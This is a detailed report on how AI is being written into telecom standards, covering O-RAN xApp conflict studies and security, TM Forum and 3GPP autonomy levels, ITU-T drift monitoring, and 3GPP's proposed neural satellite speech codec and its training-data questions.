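Testing each application on its own does not solve the problem. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh note in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) that O-RAN specifications require offline training and validation, but conflicts can still arise in operation. In the example, the operator could lower the energy saver's limit to 70 and remove sleeping cells from the load balancer's list, but it would have to know both suppliers' rules. If one of the rules were a neural network, there might be no threshold to lower.

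### What the experiments found

Simple rules work well for simple conflicts. Sultana and colleagues tested one with real phones and radio signals at a laboratory near Washington. They used one base station, three phones and two slices, which are shares of the network's capacity set aside for particular users. One xApp favoured the priority slice and the other divided capacity equally, and each sent its allocation every ten seconds. In ten runs without conflict control, the standard deviation of download speed averaged 2.96 Mbps. In ten runs in which the controller always rejected the equal-split xApp's conflicting instructions, it averaged 0.65 Mbps, a fall of 78 per cent. Average speed rose slightly, from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbps. This case was easy because the conflict was direct and the researchers had decided beforehand which application's instructions to accept.

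*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) reports a simulation in which a coverage application and an energy saver both set transmit power. The paper's method intervened 30 per cent less often than a fixed-priority rule and improved the performance measures involved.

The study closest to the example is *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026). It used a simulation of 100 users, nine radio units and four xApps, including a load balancer and an energy saver that switches off underused cells. Over 30 runs, the controller detected an average of 118 conflicts per run. It postponed action on 66.8 per cent, intervened in 19.8 per cent and tolerated 13.4 per cent. The load balancer and energy saver had the lowest severity score of the six xApp pairs, 0.018, against 0.241 for the worst. That is mildly reassuring about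 the cell B loop, but every run used the same network layout and operating profile.

In the simulation, the selective controller did worse overall than one that always intervened. Wadud and colleagues scored each decision by its estimated benefit minus its cost. Their selective controller averaged 0.132 per intervention, 3.9 times as much as the controller that always intervened. But averaged over all conflicts, it scored 0.027, compared with 0.034 for always intervening and 0.047 for intervening whenever the estimated benefit exceeded the cost.

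An operator would rather know about a conflict before it installs an application. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, recorded how an energy saver and a throughput application each behaved alone, then predicted how the network would behave with both. The more often an application sends instructions, the more weight it gets:

w_i = (1/τ_i) / Σ_j (1/τ_j)

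Here τ_i is the time between application i's instructions. If the energy saver sends an instruction every 2 seconds and the throughput application every 10, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6. The predicted distribution of any quantity is the weighted average of the two recorded distributions.

The team tested this on Colosseum, a radio network emulator, with one base station and three user devices. It measured error as the largest gap between the predicted and actual cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was at most 0.17 for throughput across three timing arrangements, but reached 0.45 for the allocation of radio resources. When each application ran alone, the resulting allocations differed almost completely, with a gap of 0.99, but the gap in throughput was only 0.34, so two applications can conflict over a setting without users noticing much.

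The method assumes that each application behaves the same way alongside others as it does alone, and Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall when applications react strongly to each other. The prediction is least trustworthy in cases like the cell B loop, where each application only reacts to the other.

On real hardware, the effect of an instruction can also depend on the base station. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) ran competing applications on a testbed with five phones for 276 control cycles, about 17 minutes. One application capped each of three slices at roughly a third of capacity or less, while others guaranteed one phone in each slice 40 per cent. In the first 150 cycles, slices exceeded their caps in 39 per cent of measurements, because the base station's software treated a cap as a weighting,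 not a ceiling. An application that behaves well with one maker's base station may therefore behave differently with another's. The study's conflict detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts, but these counts are weak evidence of how common conflicts are, because the researchers set the applications up to conflict and the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds.

These tests were all small or simulated. They show that controllers can detect and reduce conflicts, but none covered a city-wide network running applications from a dozen suppliers.

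### Security of third-party applications

An xApp reads measurements from the network and sends instructions to base stations, so an operator that installs one gives an outside company's code some control over its service. A faulty or malicious application could expose data or degrade many cells at once, and a bad update could make a safe application do the same. An attacker who corrupts the measurements can also mislead an AI model without touching its software. Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, point out that each open interface gives attackers another possible way in.

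They also see advantages in Open RAN. An operator can isolate or patch one component without replacing the whole system, and can choose its own security software to watch for unusual traffic. In a closed system, the operator has to wait for the vendor's update.

EU member states' cybersecurity authorities reported in May 2022 that the Alliance's specifications were not yet mature enough or secure by design. In July 2022, the Alliance's chairman, Andre Fuetsch, said it had "always taken security very seriously" and had just turned its security group into a full technical work group, according to Converge Digest's *O-RAN Alliance publishes 52 new specifications* (2022). The Alliance has since studied zero-trust architecture, in which no component gets access just because it is inside the network. In July 2026 it published security requirements and tests for radio units, and it has prepared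 similar ones for distributed units.

The tests for radio and distributed units cover equipment, so they cannot establish whether an xApp with valid credentials will send a harmful instruction. Chih-Lin I and colleagues also note that when the model, the controller and the base station come from different suppliers, the operator has to check which version of the model is running after each update or rollback.

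### How an alliance's text becomes an ETSI standard

The Alliance approves its specifications in four steps, which it describes in *Inside O-RAN specification development* (2026). A work group approves the text, then the Technical Steering Committee does. Members then have 60 days to review patent questions, and the board makes the final decision. The Alliance publishes a batch of specifications three times a year.

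The O-RAN Alliance can submit a document to ETSI as a Publicly Available Specification. To do so, an organisation must be a legal entity, have signed a cooperation agreement and have a patent policy compatible with ETSI's. In exceptional cases, it can accept ETSI's patent policy instead. ETSI's committee for mobile standards reviews the text and can request revisions. If the committee approves the text, ETSI publishes it under an ETSI number as a Technical Specification or Technical Report. Publication does not make it a harmonised standard.

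ETSI adopted its first O-RAN specification in 2022. According to the O-RAN Alliance, it published seven more in January 2024, covering the overall architecture and the A1 interface. It has since added text on E2. The US standards organisation ATIS has also published O-RAN specifications. TelecomTV's *ETSI releases first O-RAN specification* reported that Claire Chauvin of Orange, an Alliance board member, said public and commercial buyers in various countries wanted ETSI's endorsement.

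Although ETSI has endorsed the specifications, the cover of its *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) carries a notice that ETSI took the text over "as is" and gives no warranty of its accuracy or completeness. ETSI's versions also lag behind the Alliance's. ETSI's *E2 interface* (2024) reproduced version 4.01 of the Alliance's text when it was published in October 2024, the same month the Alliance announced version 6.00. A buyer who cites the ETSI number in a tender may therefore be asking for an older interface than the one suppliers are building.

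### Can an alliance be a fair rule-maker?

The Alliance's founders were all operators, and operators still hold key posts. Thomas Lips of Deutsche Telekom chairs the board, and Chih-Lin I of China Mobile co-chairs the steering committee. If a supplier loses an argument in a work group, the final decision goes to a board chaired by one of its customers. In 3GPP, by contrast, suppliers and operators vote under the same rules, and no board has to consent to the approved text.

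In August 2021 Nokia suspended its technical work in the Alliance, fearing US penalties because some Chinese members were on a US trade blacklist. It resumed the work the next month, after the Alliance changed its participation rules.

The Alliance replies that its specifications come from contributions, debate and compromise among companies from different parts of the world, and it offers all its technical documents for download. It also says its architecture does not conflict with 3GPP's. These are good answers to the charge of secrecy but weaker ones on control, because free access to a finished document gives the reader no say in it. ETSI's review provides some outside scrutiny, but the comments that the Alliance reported adopting in July 2026 were editorial.

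The strongest argument for the O-RAN Alliance is that it specified interfaces the formal standards system had left closed. 3GPP's members include the vendors whose base station software xApps would partly replace, and those vendors had little commercial reason to hurry. The drawback is that everyone has one more body to coordinate with, and the number of bodies is still growing. Operators, suppliers and research institutions founded a separate AI-RAN Alliance in 2024. At a session in March 2026, US officials and that alliance's chair discussed where coordination on standards was failing, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *2026.03 IORS* (2026).

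### Deployment in 2026

Open RAN equipment is in commercial use. The Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile has deployed 350,000 cells with equipment from several suppliers, according to TelecomTV's *O-RAN ALLIANCE Summit MWC 2026* (2026). DISH built a new 5G network on Open RAN in the United States, and Vodafone has added it to an existing network. But the research firm Dell'Oro found that the five largest suppliers of radio networks remained the same in the first quarter of 2026, the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog reported.

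The controllers are less widespread than the equipment. Chih-Lin I and colleagues, who have an interest in stressing success, describe them as in use "in operator labs and research testbeds". According to a press release that AAP carried, 64 companies took part in the Alliance's test events at 19 laboratories in autumn 2025, and some of the scenarios were entering commercial operation.

The Alliance itself sounded more confident in April 2026, with the headline *AI-driven network intelligence is moving from experimentation to industrial-scale deployments!* The uses it lists, though, are mostly in operations, such as setting up equipment automatically, spotting anomalies and tracing the causes of faults. Those jobs suit the slower controller or the management system, and an operator can do them without letting an outside supplier's xApp control its cells several times a second. The Alliance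 also lists fragmented data and inconsistent data models among the remaining problems, and wants faster standardisation of O1, the interface that supplies the data rApps use to train their models.

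## Autonomy levels and monitoring rules for networks that run themselves

TM Forum, an association of operators and their software suppliers, has published a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of the work of running a network is left to software. ITU-T has separately published guidance on checking whether the AI in a running network is still accurate. Operators are not required to follow either document.

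### The scale

TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides the running of a network into five kinds of task. Awareness is collecting data and noticing a change, analysis is finding out why it happened, decision is choosing what to do, and execution is doing it. Intent is the goal, such as a maximum repair time. In 3GPP's *Concepts and background*, intent handling also includes turning the goal into detailed instructions and checking afterwards whether the network met it.

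| Level | TM Forum's name | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | High autonomy | System | System | System | System | Both |
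| 5 | Full autonomy | System | System | System | System | System |

"Both" describes any task that people and the system share, whether the system makes one in twenty decisions or nineteen in twenty.

TM Forum assigns autonomy levels to scenarios, each of which combines one operation with one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out that Level 4 covers only "select scenarios", a limit given in a row of the table of levels that press releases usually omit. Only Level 5 applies to all scenarios.

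### Where the other scales differ

3GPP has its own scale in TS 28.100, which ETSI published in Europe as *Levels of autonomous network* (2024). The table in 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* matches TM Forum's in every cell. The level names differ slightly, with TM Forum's "partial" Level 2 called "preliminary" in 3GPP and its "high" Level 4 called "advanced". ITU-T's Y.3173 (2020) rates the "intelligence" of networks on a similar six-step scale. Its five dimensions are demand mapping, data collection, analysis, decision and action implementation, which correspond closely to TM Forum's tasks.

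The disagreements are mostly outside the tables. Under 3GPP's rules, if a decision that a person has reviewed conflicts with one the system generated, the person's decision prevails at every level, including Level 5. TM Forum describes Level 5 as a state with no humans involved, in which machines generate their own intents and could choose between customer experience and carbon emissions. It adds that some operators may never want this. (Whether operators keep an override over AI agents is also part of the dispute about the 6G core.)

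TM Forum also requires more than 3GPP does at Level 4. Under its definition, a Level 4 network must use AI, software must handle the control room's work from end to end in the chosen scenarios, and a fault should need at most one site visit. 3GPP considers only who performs each task, so a system built entirely on conventional rules could in principle reach 3GPP's Level 4.

3GPP describes a network's overall autonomy level even more vaguely, as a "comprehensive reflection" of the levels in individual areas and scenarios, with no formula for combining them. It has since studied how to evaluate autonomy levels in a separate Release 19 report, which ETSI published as *Study on evaluation of autonomous network levels* (2025).

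ITU-T has another scale, M.3385 (2023), for AI in telecom operation and management. TTC's Japanese edition cites Y.3173, TS 28.100 and TM Forum's method, as well as a general technique for weighting criteria by comparing them in pairs. A report of "Level 3" is therefore incomplete unless the operator names the scale.

None of the scales requires an operator to reach a particular level. The binding requirements in TS 28.100 apply to the management software. According to 3GPP's *Generic MnS requirements*, for example, Level 1 software "shall" let an authorised user specify the rules for recovering from faults, collecting data and filtering alarms.

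### One failed cell at three levels

A cell might stop transmitting an hour after a software update. 3GPP's *Generic autonomous network level* divides fault management between people and software at each autonomy level. 3GPP's *Generic autonomy capability description for management system* lists the possible remedies: reset the hardware or software, switch to backup hardware, or return to an earlier software version.

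At Level 2, the system collects alarms, performance data and configuration data. It uses rules specified by engineers to filter out redundant alarms, detect that the cell has failed and trace the fault to the base station rather than the fibre link behind it. An engineer in the control room has to work out that the update caused the failure and decide to reverse it, and the system then carries out her order. If she is busy with another fault, the town has no service from that cell until she gets to it.

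At Level 3, the system also looks for the root cause and, for certain faults, chooses the remedy. For example, an operator's rule might tell the system to restart a cell that fails within 24 hours of an update and, if that does not help, to reverse the update. The system could do both before anyone reads the alarm. An engineer no longer has to approve each repair for faults that the operator's rules cover. The engineer still decides what to do about other faults, such as a configuration error with no rule.

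At Level 4, the operator's engineers no longer have to write the rules. They set an intent, for example that a failed cell should return to service within 15 minutes, and specify how the system may interpret it. The system derives its own rules without human approval, picks a remedy and reports whether it met the target. The engineers may learn only from the morning's report that the system now reverses updates at night, possibly including a security patch.

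TM Forum's target for Level 4 fault management keeps manual review for certain faults and for high-risk commands. If a cell's power amplifier burns out, a technician still has to visit the site, with a diagnosis from the system. Operators may differ on whether reversing an update is high-risk, so two Level 4 networks can treat the same failure differently.

Goals can also conflict, as they did for the energy saver and load balancer in the Open RAN example. TM Forum acknowledges that a Level 4 system may be unable to resolve such conflicts. ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026), a report by its group on automated management, calls conflicts between several intents "an ongoing challenge".

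### What operators have reached

In 2024 about two dozen operators, including Orange, Telefónica and MTN, tested a common questionnaire on fault management in the RAN and the core. One question, worth 5 per cent of the score, was whether the system supports automatic data collection, with four possible answers ranging from fully automatic to manual. After the first round, TM Forum rewrote the questionnaires because the scores were not comparable enough. In the second round the average was 2.8 for the RAN and 2.5 for the core, while some participants had committed to reaching Level 4 by 2025.

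Operators often reported higher figures for themselves. China Mobile put its overall level in 2023 at 3.2, and China Telecom put its own above 3. TM Forum published these figures with a warning that they are not truly comparable.

By mid-2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, according to Telecoms Tech News, and 81 per cent of operators were aiming for Level 4 or above by 2030. But in a TM Forum survey, 21 per cent put themselves at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. The validations and the survey results are compatible because a validation covers one scenario, while the survey covers the operator's whole network.

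NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned one of the validations with Ericsson in June 2026. The scenario concerns atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and disrupts fixed wireless service. An AI agent predicts the disruption, isolates the cause, and generates and applies a fix that it can automatically undo. All eight capabilities assessed got the highest score, which gave the scenario a level of 4.0. Ericsson says the system works without human intervention in "the standard operational flow".

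Rakuten Mobile's Level 4 assessment is similarly narrow and covers energy optimisation in the RAN. The company estimates that the system saves about 20 per cent of RAN energy. Its own engineers, Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), note in *6G* that nobody has measured this saving independently.

Surveys differ widely on how autonomous operators' networks are. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6 per cent of operators classified themselves as Level 4. According to Telecoms Tech News, the research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and puts 60 per cent of those in Asia-Pacific at "advanced autonomy". TeckNexus also found that none of the 50 had removed human review of exceptions.

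### Problems with the scale

Most published levels are self-assessments, and operators have commercial reasons to score themselves generously. A more basic problem is that the questions can reward having a feature regardless of how well it works. The sample question on data collection, for example, is about what the system supports. TM Forum measures results separately, with indicators such as the average time to repair a fault, so an operator could raise its level by buying new features without repairing faults any faster.

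Averages can also hide weak areas. Suppose an operator scores 4 for the RAN, the core and its internet transport network, but 1 for fixed access. With equal weights the average is 3.25, which suggests a mostly autonomous network, but people still do nearly all the work when a customer's home line fails. The levels are also only a ranking. Nothing establishes that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4, so an average to one decimal place is more precise than the scale allows. Scores also depend on the scenario chosen. In the 2024 pilot, the average for core network stability was 3.5, a full level above the average for fault management in the core.

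TM Forum's 90 per cent automation target for fault management has a similar weakness. It measures the share of fault types that the system can process automatically. The remaining 10 per cent of types could include the most frequent fault, or one that could take a whole city offline.

Level 4 has meanwhile become a selling point. TM Forum is promoting its June 2026 event with the line "Level 4 is closer than ever" (*Autonomous Networks summit*). Suppliers also have an interest in Level 4, since they sell the software that raises the score. Huawei had 17 of the named contributors to the 2024 guide, more than any other company, and several of the guide's diagrams still carry Huawei confidentiality labels. In *From 5G-Advanced to AI-Native Networks* (2026), a talk for the industry group GTI, Mathias Gabrysch described Level 4 by 2030 as the shared target of operators and vendors, but said concrete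 proof of cost savings and revenue growth was lacking.

Supporters of the scale have good answers to some of these criticisms. The consultancy Bain argues in *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* that many operators struggled to decide where to invest because the industry had no common measure of autonomy. A questionnaire that exposes a manual step can help operators decide, even if its score is imprecise. Defining autonomy levels by scenario also answers the complaint about averages, if operators publish the scenarios. Level 4 allows a human to review exceptions, so TeckNexus's finding does not show that operators have exaggerated.

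TM Forum offers a validation service as an alternative to self-assessment and presents it as independent in a press release carried by Fierce Network, *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. The service is independent of the operator being assessed, but less independent of the scale, because TM Forum wrote and promotes the scale and has the operators and suppliers as members. Validation is still a clear improvement on a self-assessed figure in an annual report.

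The scale works best when one operator uses it to track one scenario over several years. It is a poor basis for ranking operators, and a regulator should not treat a high level as evidence of safety. ETSI's report describes automation as predictable and autonomy as "adaptive but less predictable", and the levels do not measure predictability. They also do not affect legal duties of human oversight, such as those in the EU's AI Act.

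### Monitoring the AI: ITU-T Q.4081

A Level 4 system that repairs cells may have learned from last year's faults. Refik Üstok, who represents DOCOMO Euro-Labs in 3GPP and the O-RAN Alliance, told TelecomTV in *Shaping AI's role in 6G* that operators want AI to move from advising to acting, and that they must be able to troubleshoot it when something goes wrong. ITU-T's contribution to this is Recommendation Q.4081.

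The project entered ITU-T's work programme in June 2023 with backing from China Telecom, China Unicom, Zhejiang Lab and Xi'an Jiaotong University. It was needed, according to ITU's *Methods and metrics for monitoring ML/AI in future networks including IMT-2020* (2023), because no standard gave a comprehensive guide to monitoring metrics. Study Group 11 consented to the text on 26 November 2025, and ITU approved it on 13 January 2026.

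According to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*, the Recommendation covers monitoring of input data, model performance, the use of resources such as computing power, and drift. One layer of a monitoring system collects data from the network, a second analyses them and a third presents the results, which then feed back into the network's AI.

Drift is a model's gradual loss of accuracy when the network changes after training. The official summary of ITU's *Methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning/artificial intelligence in future networks* (2026) lists two kinds: data drift, in which the inputs change, and concept drift, in which the inputs look the same but the right answer for them has changed.

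Take a model that forecasts a cell's traffic from the number of connected phones. During training, 50 per cent of hours were quiet, 30 per cent were moderate and 20 per cent were busy. Then a shopping centre opens, and the shares become 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The population stability index, a statistic in wide use outside telecoms, measures the shift:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of hours in each group during training and qᵢ is the share now. The quiet hours contribute 0.10, the moderate hours nothing and the busy hours 0.14, for a total of 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, operators should look into a value above 0.1, and a value above 0.25 is serious. The operator can calculate this without knowing whether any forecast was wrong.

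If the number of phones stays the same but the operator launches an unlimited video plan and each phone downloads twice as much, the index is zero and every forecast is too low. Only a comparison of forecasts with actual traffic reveals this concept drift. Actual traffic is known within the hour, but the actual cause of a cell failure may never be available to check a diagnosis against unless an engineer records it, and a Level 4 system leaves fewer engineers to do so.

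The CSI compression simulation by Huang and colleagues showed that monitoring only the results is not enough either, so Q.4081 is right to include input data as well as performance.

When performance falls, the operator should take "appropriate maintenance measures" to restore it and use the monitoring results to decide whether to update the model. ITU leaves the choice of monitoring strategy to the use case, the data and the business requirements. That is reasonable for a text that covers uses from energy saving to fault diagnosis, but two operators can follow it and react differently to the same drift. For example, one may retrain the model within an hour while the other waits for the next quarterly update.

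ITU describes Q.4081 as "guidance and a reference", so operators would have to apply it only if a law or purchase contract required it. They also don't need it to interoperate, because an operator that doesn't monitor its models can still connect to other networks. If a model drifts, the operator's customers may be the first to notice. TM Forum could strengthen both documents by requiring evidence of drift monitoring before it validates a scenario at Level 4.

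### The focus group on AI-native networks

In July 2024, ITU-T's Study Group 13, which works on future networks, set up the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence Native for Telecommunication Networks (FG-AINN) to study networks with AI built into their core architecture from the start. Gabrysch proposes that a network isn't AI-native if it would still work without the AI. 3GPP's radio features would fail that test because they have a conventional fallback. The fallback is a good safety feature, so a network that passes the test would need some other protection.

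FG-AINN sent its 2026 work plan to 3GPP, ETSI, TM Forum and other bodies in December 2025, and an ETSI group on network intelligence replied nine days later, according to ITU's list of correspondence. ITU's records also show that in May 2026 FG-AINN told 25 groups inside and outside ITU that it had completed a draft vocabulary for AI-native networks.

The draft is titled "Technical Specification", but it is not binding. An ITU-T focus group cannot approve Recommendations, so its parent study group would have to take up the text and put it through the normal approval process. Even then, the result would be voluntary. The vocabulary could still be useful, since 3GPP's own groups have had to reconcile their AI terms and operators can choose from several autonomy scales. It will help only if the other bodies adopt the definitions instead of writing their own.

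## A satellite speech codec and the data to train it

In June 2026, 3GPP agreed to write binding text for a speech codec that runs on a neural network, 16 months after the rapporteur for its radio work had said there were no plans to specify AI models. The codec is for satellite calls at very low bit rates. The SA plenary received the proposal as document SP-260417 and approved a revised version, SP-260696. According to *The new work*, the proposal took more arguing than any other work item at the meeting, and the hard part was the data needed to train the model.

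### Why satellite calls need a new codec

A speech codec is a pair of algorithms. The encoder in the speaker's phone turns sound into a short string of bits, and the decoder at the other end turns the bits back into sound. 3GPP's *Study on Ultra Low Bit rate Speech Codecs* (2025), a draft report from SA4, its working group for speech and media, gives the lowest bit rate of any existing 3GPP codec as 4.75 kilobits per second (kbit/s). A phone that connects directly to a satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres up, may have only 1 to 3 kbit/s.

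Packet headers take up part of even that. 3GPP's *Permanent Document FS_ULBC* (2026), SA4's working file for the study, lists possible packet sizes. In one case the phone sends 144 bits every 80 milliseconds, and the header takes 56 of them. That leaves 88 bits for speech, or 1.1 kbit/s. The 4.75 kbit/s codec would need 380 bits for the same 80 milliseconds.

Larger, less frequent packets use fewer bits for headers but add delay to the conversation. SA4 estimates that when one caller is on a satellite link, the mouth-to-ear delay is 0.55 to 0.99 seconds with a packet every 80 milliseconds, and 1.03 to 1.95 seconds with one every 320 milliseconds. These estimates exclude the codec's own delay.

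Conventional codecs for these rates exist, mostly for uses such as digital radio, but a neural network could produce better sound from the same number of bits. Apple argued in *ULBC Performance Requirements* (2026) that the new codec should be as good as users expect from today's 4G calls, which commonly run at about 13 kbit/s.

### How 3GPP fixed earlier codecs

The two ends of a call must use the same codec, because a decoder built for one codec can't decode speech encoded with another. If the other caller's phone lacks the satellite codec, the core network has to decode the speech and re-encode it in a codec that phone has. Phone makers and suppliers of core network equipment therefore need compatible versions.

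3GPP has guaranteed this by publishing reference software written in C. For IVAS, a recent codec for immersive sound, the code and the test material are separate specifications, published in Europe as ETSI's *Codec for Immersive Voice and Audio Services (IVAS); C code (fixed-point)* (2026) and *Codec for Immersive Voice and Audio Services (IVAS); Test sequences* (2026). A chip maker usually writes its own faster version, runs it on the test material and compares the results with those of the reference code. If the results differ, the chip maker can trace the difference to a particular step.

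### What a trained model changes

In a conventional speech codec, engineers decide what each group of bits stands for, such as the pitch or loudness of the voice. Another company can write a decoder from a description of those choices. In a neural codec, training determines what the bits stand for.

A codec might send its 88 bits as eight 11-bit numbers (an invented split). Each number picks one of 2,048 entries in a table that the network learned, and the decoder turns the eight entries into 80 milliseconds of sound. If two companies trained the same network design on the same recordings from different random starting points, entry 1,417 might help produce an "s" in one model and part of a vowel in the other. Each codec would work well alone, but a call from one to the other would come out as noise. Compressing channel reports poses the same difficulty, which is why 3GPP is considering reference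 models and shared datasets for it.

### What 3GPP could publish

SA4 asked in its study whether the codec would be a set of model weights with a short Python script or a complete implementation. It noted that a complete implementation would limit phone makers' ability to optimise the model for their own chips. Other options leave out the weights. The table compares the main possibilities.

| 3GPP publishes | Interoperability | Competition | Later correction |
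|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights of encoder and decoder | Everyone runs the same model | Makers compete on speed and battery use | A new decoder may not understand older phones |
| The decoder in full, and a quality test for encoders | Any encoder that passes works with every decoder | Makers also compete on encoders | Makers can improve encoders at any time, but decoder faults remain |
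| Architecture and training recipe, no weights | Separately trained models learn different codes | Favours companies with data and computing power | Each maker can retrain, but the models drift further apart |
| Bitstream format and a quality test | None between separately trained models | Makers have the most freedom | Each maker repairs its own model |

The last two rows can work only if makers exchange weights or training material privately, which would defeat the purpose of a standard. A bitstream format was enough for conventional codecs because it also defined what the bits meant.

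SA4's papers point towards the first row. In *On reference code and model format* (2026), Fraunhofer IIS and Apple asked whether 3GPP should write the whole codec in C or define parts of it in a machine learning format. 3GPP's working file of February 2026 recommends using a machine learning format, with C for the interfaces and any conventional signal processing. 3GPP would publish the reference in two formats, ONNX and PyTorch. An ONNX file holds both the architecture and the weights, and many kinds of chip can run it. A PyTorch file often holds only the weights, so 3GPP would also have to publish the code that defines the network.

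C code can tie a model to one type of processor, and SA4's usual tool for counting operations does not reflect how AI chips multiply matrices. The newer formats, PyTorch and ONNX, lack C's long record of stability. SA4 warns that PyTorch files may behave differently between software versions, and that ONNX may give makers a fixed snapshot that is harder to optimise. The recommendation comes from the study stage, and the plenary's draft report records the work item's approval in one sentence, without specifying the form of the published model.

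The first row also fixes roughly how much computing every phone has to do. Dolby tested smaller versions of an existing neural codec, the Descript Audio Codec, on two phones. On the efficient cores of a 2023 phone, a version with 20 million parameters took up to 0.9 seconds to process each second of speech, which leaves almost no margin for a live call. A version with 3 million parameters took 0.31 seconds. Dolby had not yet evaluated how the smaller models sounded. Proposals to SA4 for the maximum size ranged from 3 million to 10 million parameters. The 3 million proposal also capped computation at 600 million multiplications per second, less than the 790 million that Dolby's smallest version needed.

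These limits affect competition as well as battery life. Most recent smartphones have an AI processor, but some cheaper phones would have to run the codec on the signal processor they already use for calls. A large model would exclude those phones, but a small one would reduce the speech quality that makers of expensive phones could offer.

### Testing and repairing it

Comparing outputs bit by bit is a poor way to test a neural codec, because two good implementations of the same model may produce slightly different sound. Chips round numbers differently, and makers often store weights at lower precision to save power. 3GPP would need to set a tolerance for these differences or test speech quality directly.

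Testing quality is also difficult because a neural decoder can produce a clear sound that the speaker never made. A listener who hears "fifteen" cannot know that the caller said "fifty", which matters here because the service is to include emergency calls. ITU-T's *Ls/o on Subjective quality evaluation of AI-based ultra-low bitrate voice codecs* (2025) is a letter from the study group responsible for voice quality, and Orange and Dolby's *On the use of objective metrics in ULBC standardization* (2026) deals with scores that software calculates. In SA4's February file, the sections on performance with noisy speech and over the satellite channel were still empty.

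Repairing a neural codec is harder still. When a conventional codec mishandles an input, an engineer can find the faulty line of code, and 3GPP can correct it with a change request. A neural codec that garbles the tones of Vietnamese has no single faulty line, so someone has to retrain the model, probably with more Vietnamese speech, and then check that it has not become worse in other languages. If the decoder changes, a phone with the new version may not be able to decode speech from a phone with the old one, so phones would have to agree on a version at the start of each call, or the network would have to convert between versions.

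Freezing only the decoder, as in the second row of the table, avoids much of this trouble because a maker could retrain its encoder to work around some faults without breaking calls to older phones. That makes it the better choice for a codec that may stay in use for decades, provided the quality test is strict enough to catch poor encoders. 3GPP would still have to publish a trained decoder, and so would still face the question of what data trained it.

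### The legal question the plenary passed on

The plenary approved the work item without answering that question. According to the draft report, the SA chair was to inform the Project Co-ordination Group about "3GPP involvement and legal requirements related to the dataset needed to train" the model. According to *What a plenary is*, the meeting decided that this matter was not its own to settle. The co-ordination group is a sensible place for it, since the partners that vote there also publish the standards.

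The draft report gives no arguments on this point and does not name the company that raised the issue, so nobody can attribute a position on licences, consent or liability to a particular participant. SA4's earlier papers don't fill the gap, since none of the design constraints in the February file concerns training data and the draft study report has no heading for it. The problems are still fairly easy to infer from how companies train speech models and from 3GPP's legal form.

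Licences are the most immediate problem. Suppose a company trains its candidate codec on 5,000 hours of audiobooks under a licence that covers its own products. If 3GPP selects that codec, every phone maker will ship a model trained on those recordings, and the publisher may object that it never agreed to this. Publishing the recordings as well, so that others could retrain the model, would need much broader permission.

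A company can own a recording without having the speaker's consent to train on it. Because a voice can identify a person, EU data protection law can apply to recordings, and it lets speakers who consented withdraw their consent. Withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful, but it can prevent anyone from using the recording again. If enough speakers withdrew, 3GPP could no longer repeat the training to correct the model. A codec for worldwide use also needs speakers of many languages, from countries with different rules.

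Liability is awkward because 3GPP is not a legal entity, so it can't sign a licence for recordings or answer a claim from a speaker. Each partner publishes the text under its own country's law, so a dispute about one set of weights could involve several partners. Declaring essential patents offers little help as a model, because that system works when the participating companies own most of the patents. The people in a speech dataset are unlikely to be members of 3GPP, and most would never learn that their voices were used in a telephone standard.

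Whoever holds the data also has a commercial advantage. If the winning company keeps its recordings, its rivals can run the model but cannot retrain it, and 3GPP would depend on that company for corrections. A shared dataset would reduce this advantage, but one of the partners or a contractor would have to store it, handle requests from speakers and pay for the licences. Members that pool data would also have to comply with competition law, which applies to all 3GPP activities, as delegates are routinely reminded at plenaries.

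A shared dataset would also make it harder to select a codec fairly. SA4 already wants to keep the packet-loss patterns for its comparison tests secret from the companies that submit candidates. It would have to keep the test recordings secret too, since a model trained on them would get an inflated score.

3GPP had already faced part of this problem. Its document list for the December 2025 SA plenary has eight documents under the heading "Dataset and model parameters exchange", including a letter from the radio group about specifying a dataset. Radio channel data raise fewer difficulties, because companies can generate them in a simulator and they contain nobody's voice. A speech codec needs recordings of people, or synthetic speech from a model trained on such recordings.

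The least burdensome solution would be for each company to train on its own data and sign a declaration that it has the necessary rights. This resembles the patent routine and has the same weakness: if nobody checks the declaration, its reliability depends on the company's own records. 3GPP could also ask the winner to deposit its training recipe and a list of its sources with one of the partners, so that another company could take over if the winner left the market or refused to make a correction. Depositing all the recordings would be better for repairs but would give that partner all the legal duties described above.

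The June action set no deadline, and it is unclear whether the co-ordination group has decided anything since. Companies training candidates in the meantime don't know what evidence about their data 3GPP will require. If the requirements arrive after 3GPP has selected a codec, the winner may have to retrain its model on different recordings, and SA4 would then have to repeat the listening tests.

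## The dispute over AI agents in the 6G core network

3GPP has to decide whether AI agents should run parts of the 6G core network, which is a larger decision than whether to put one trained model into a standard, as the satellite codec would. In 5G, the analytics function (NWDAF) only supplies predictions, and other functions decide what to do with them. Under the 6G proposals, agents would interpret what a user wants, plan a response and get other network functions to carry it out.

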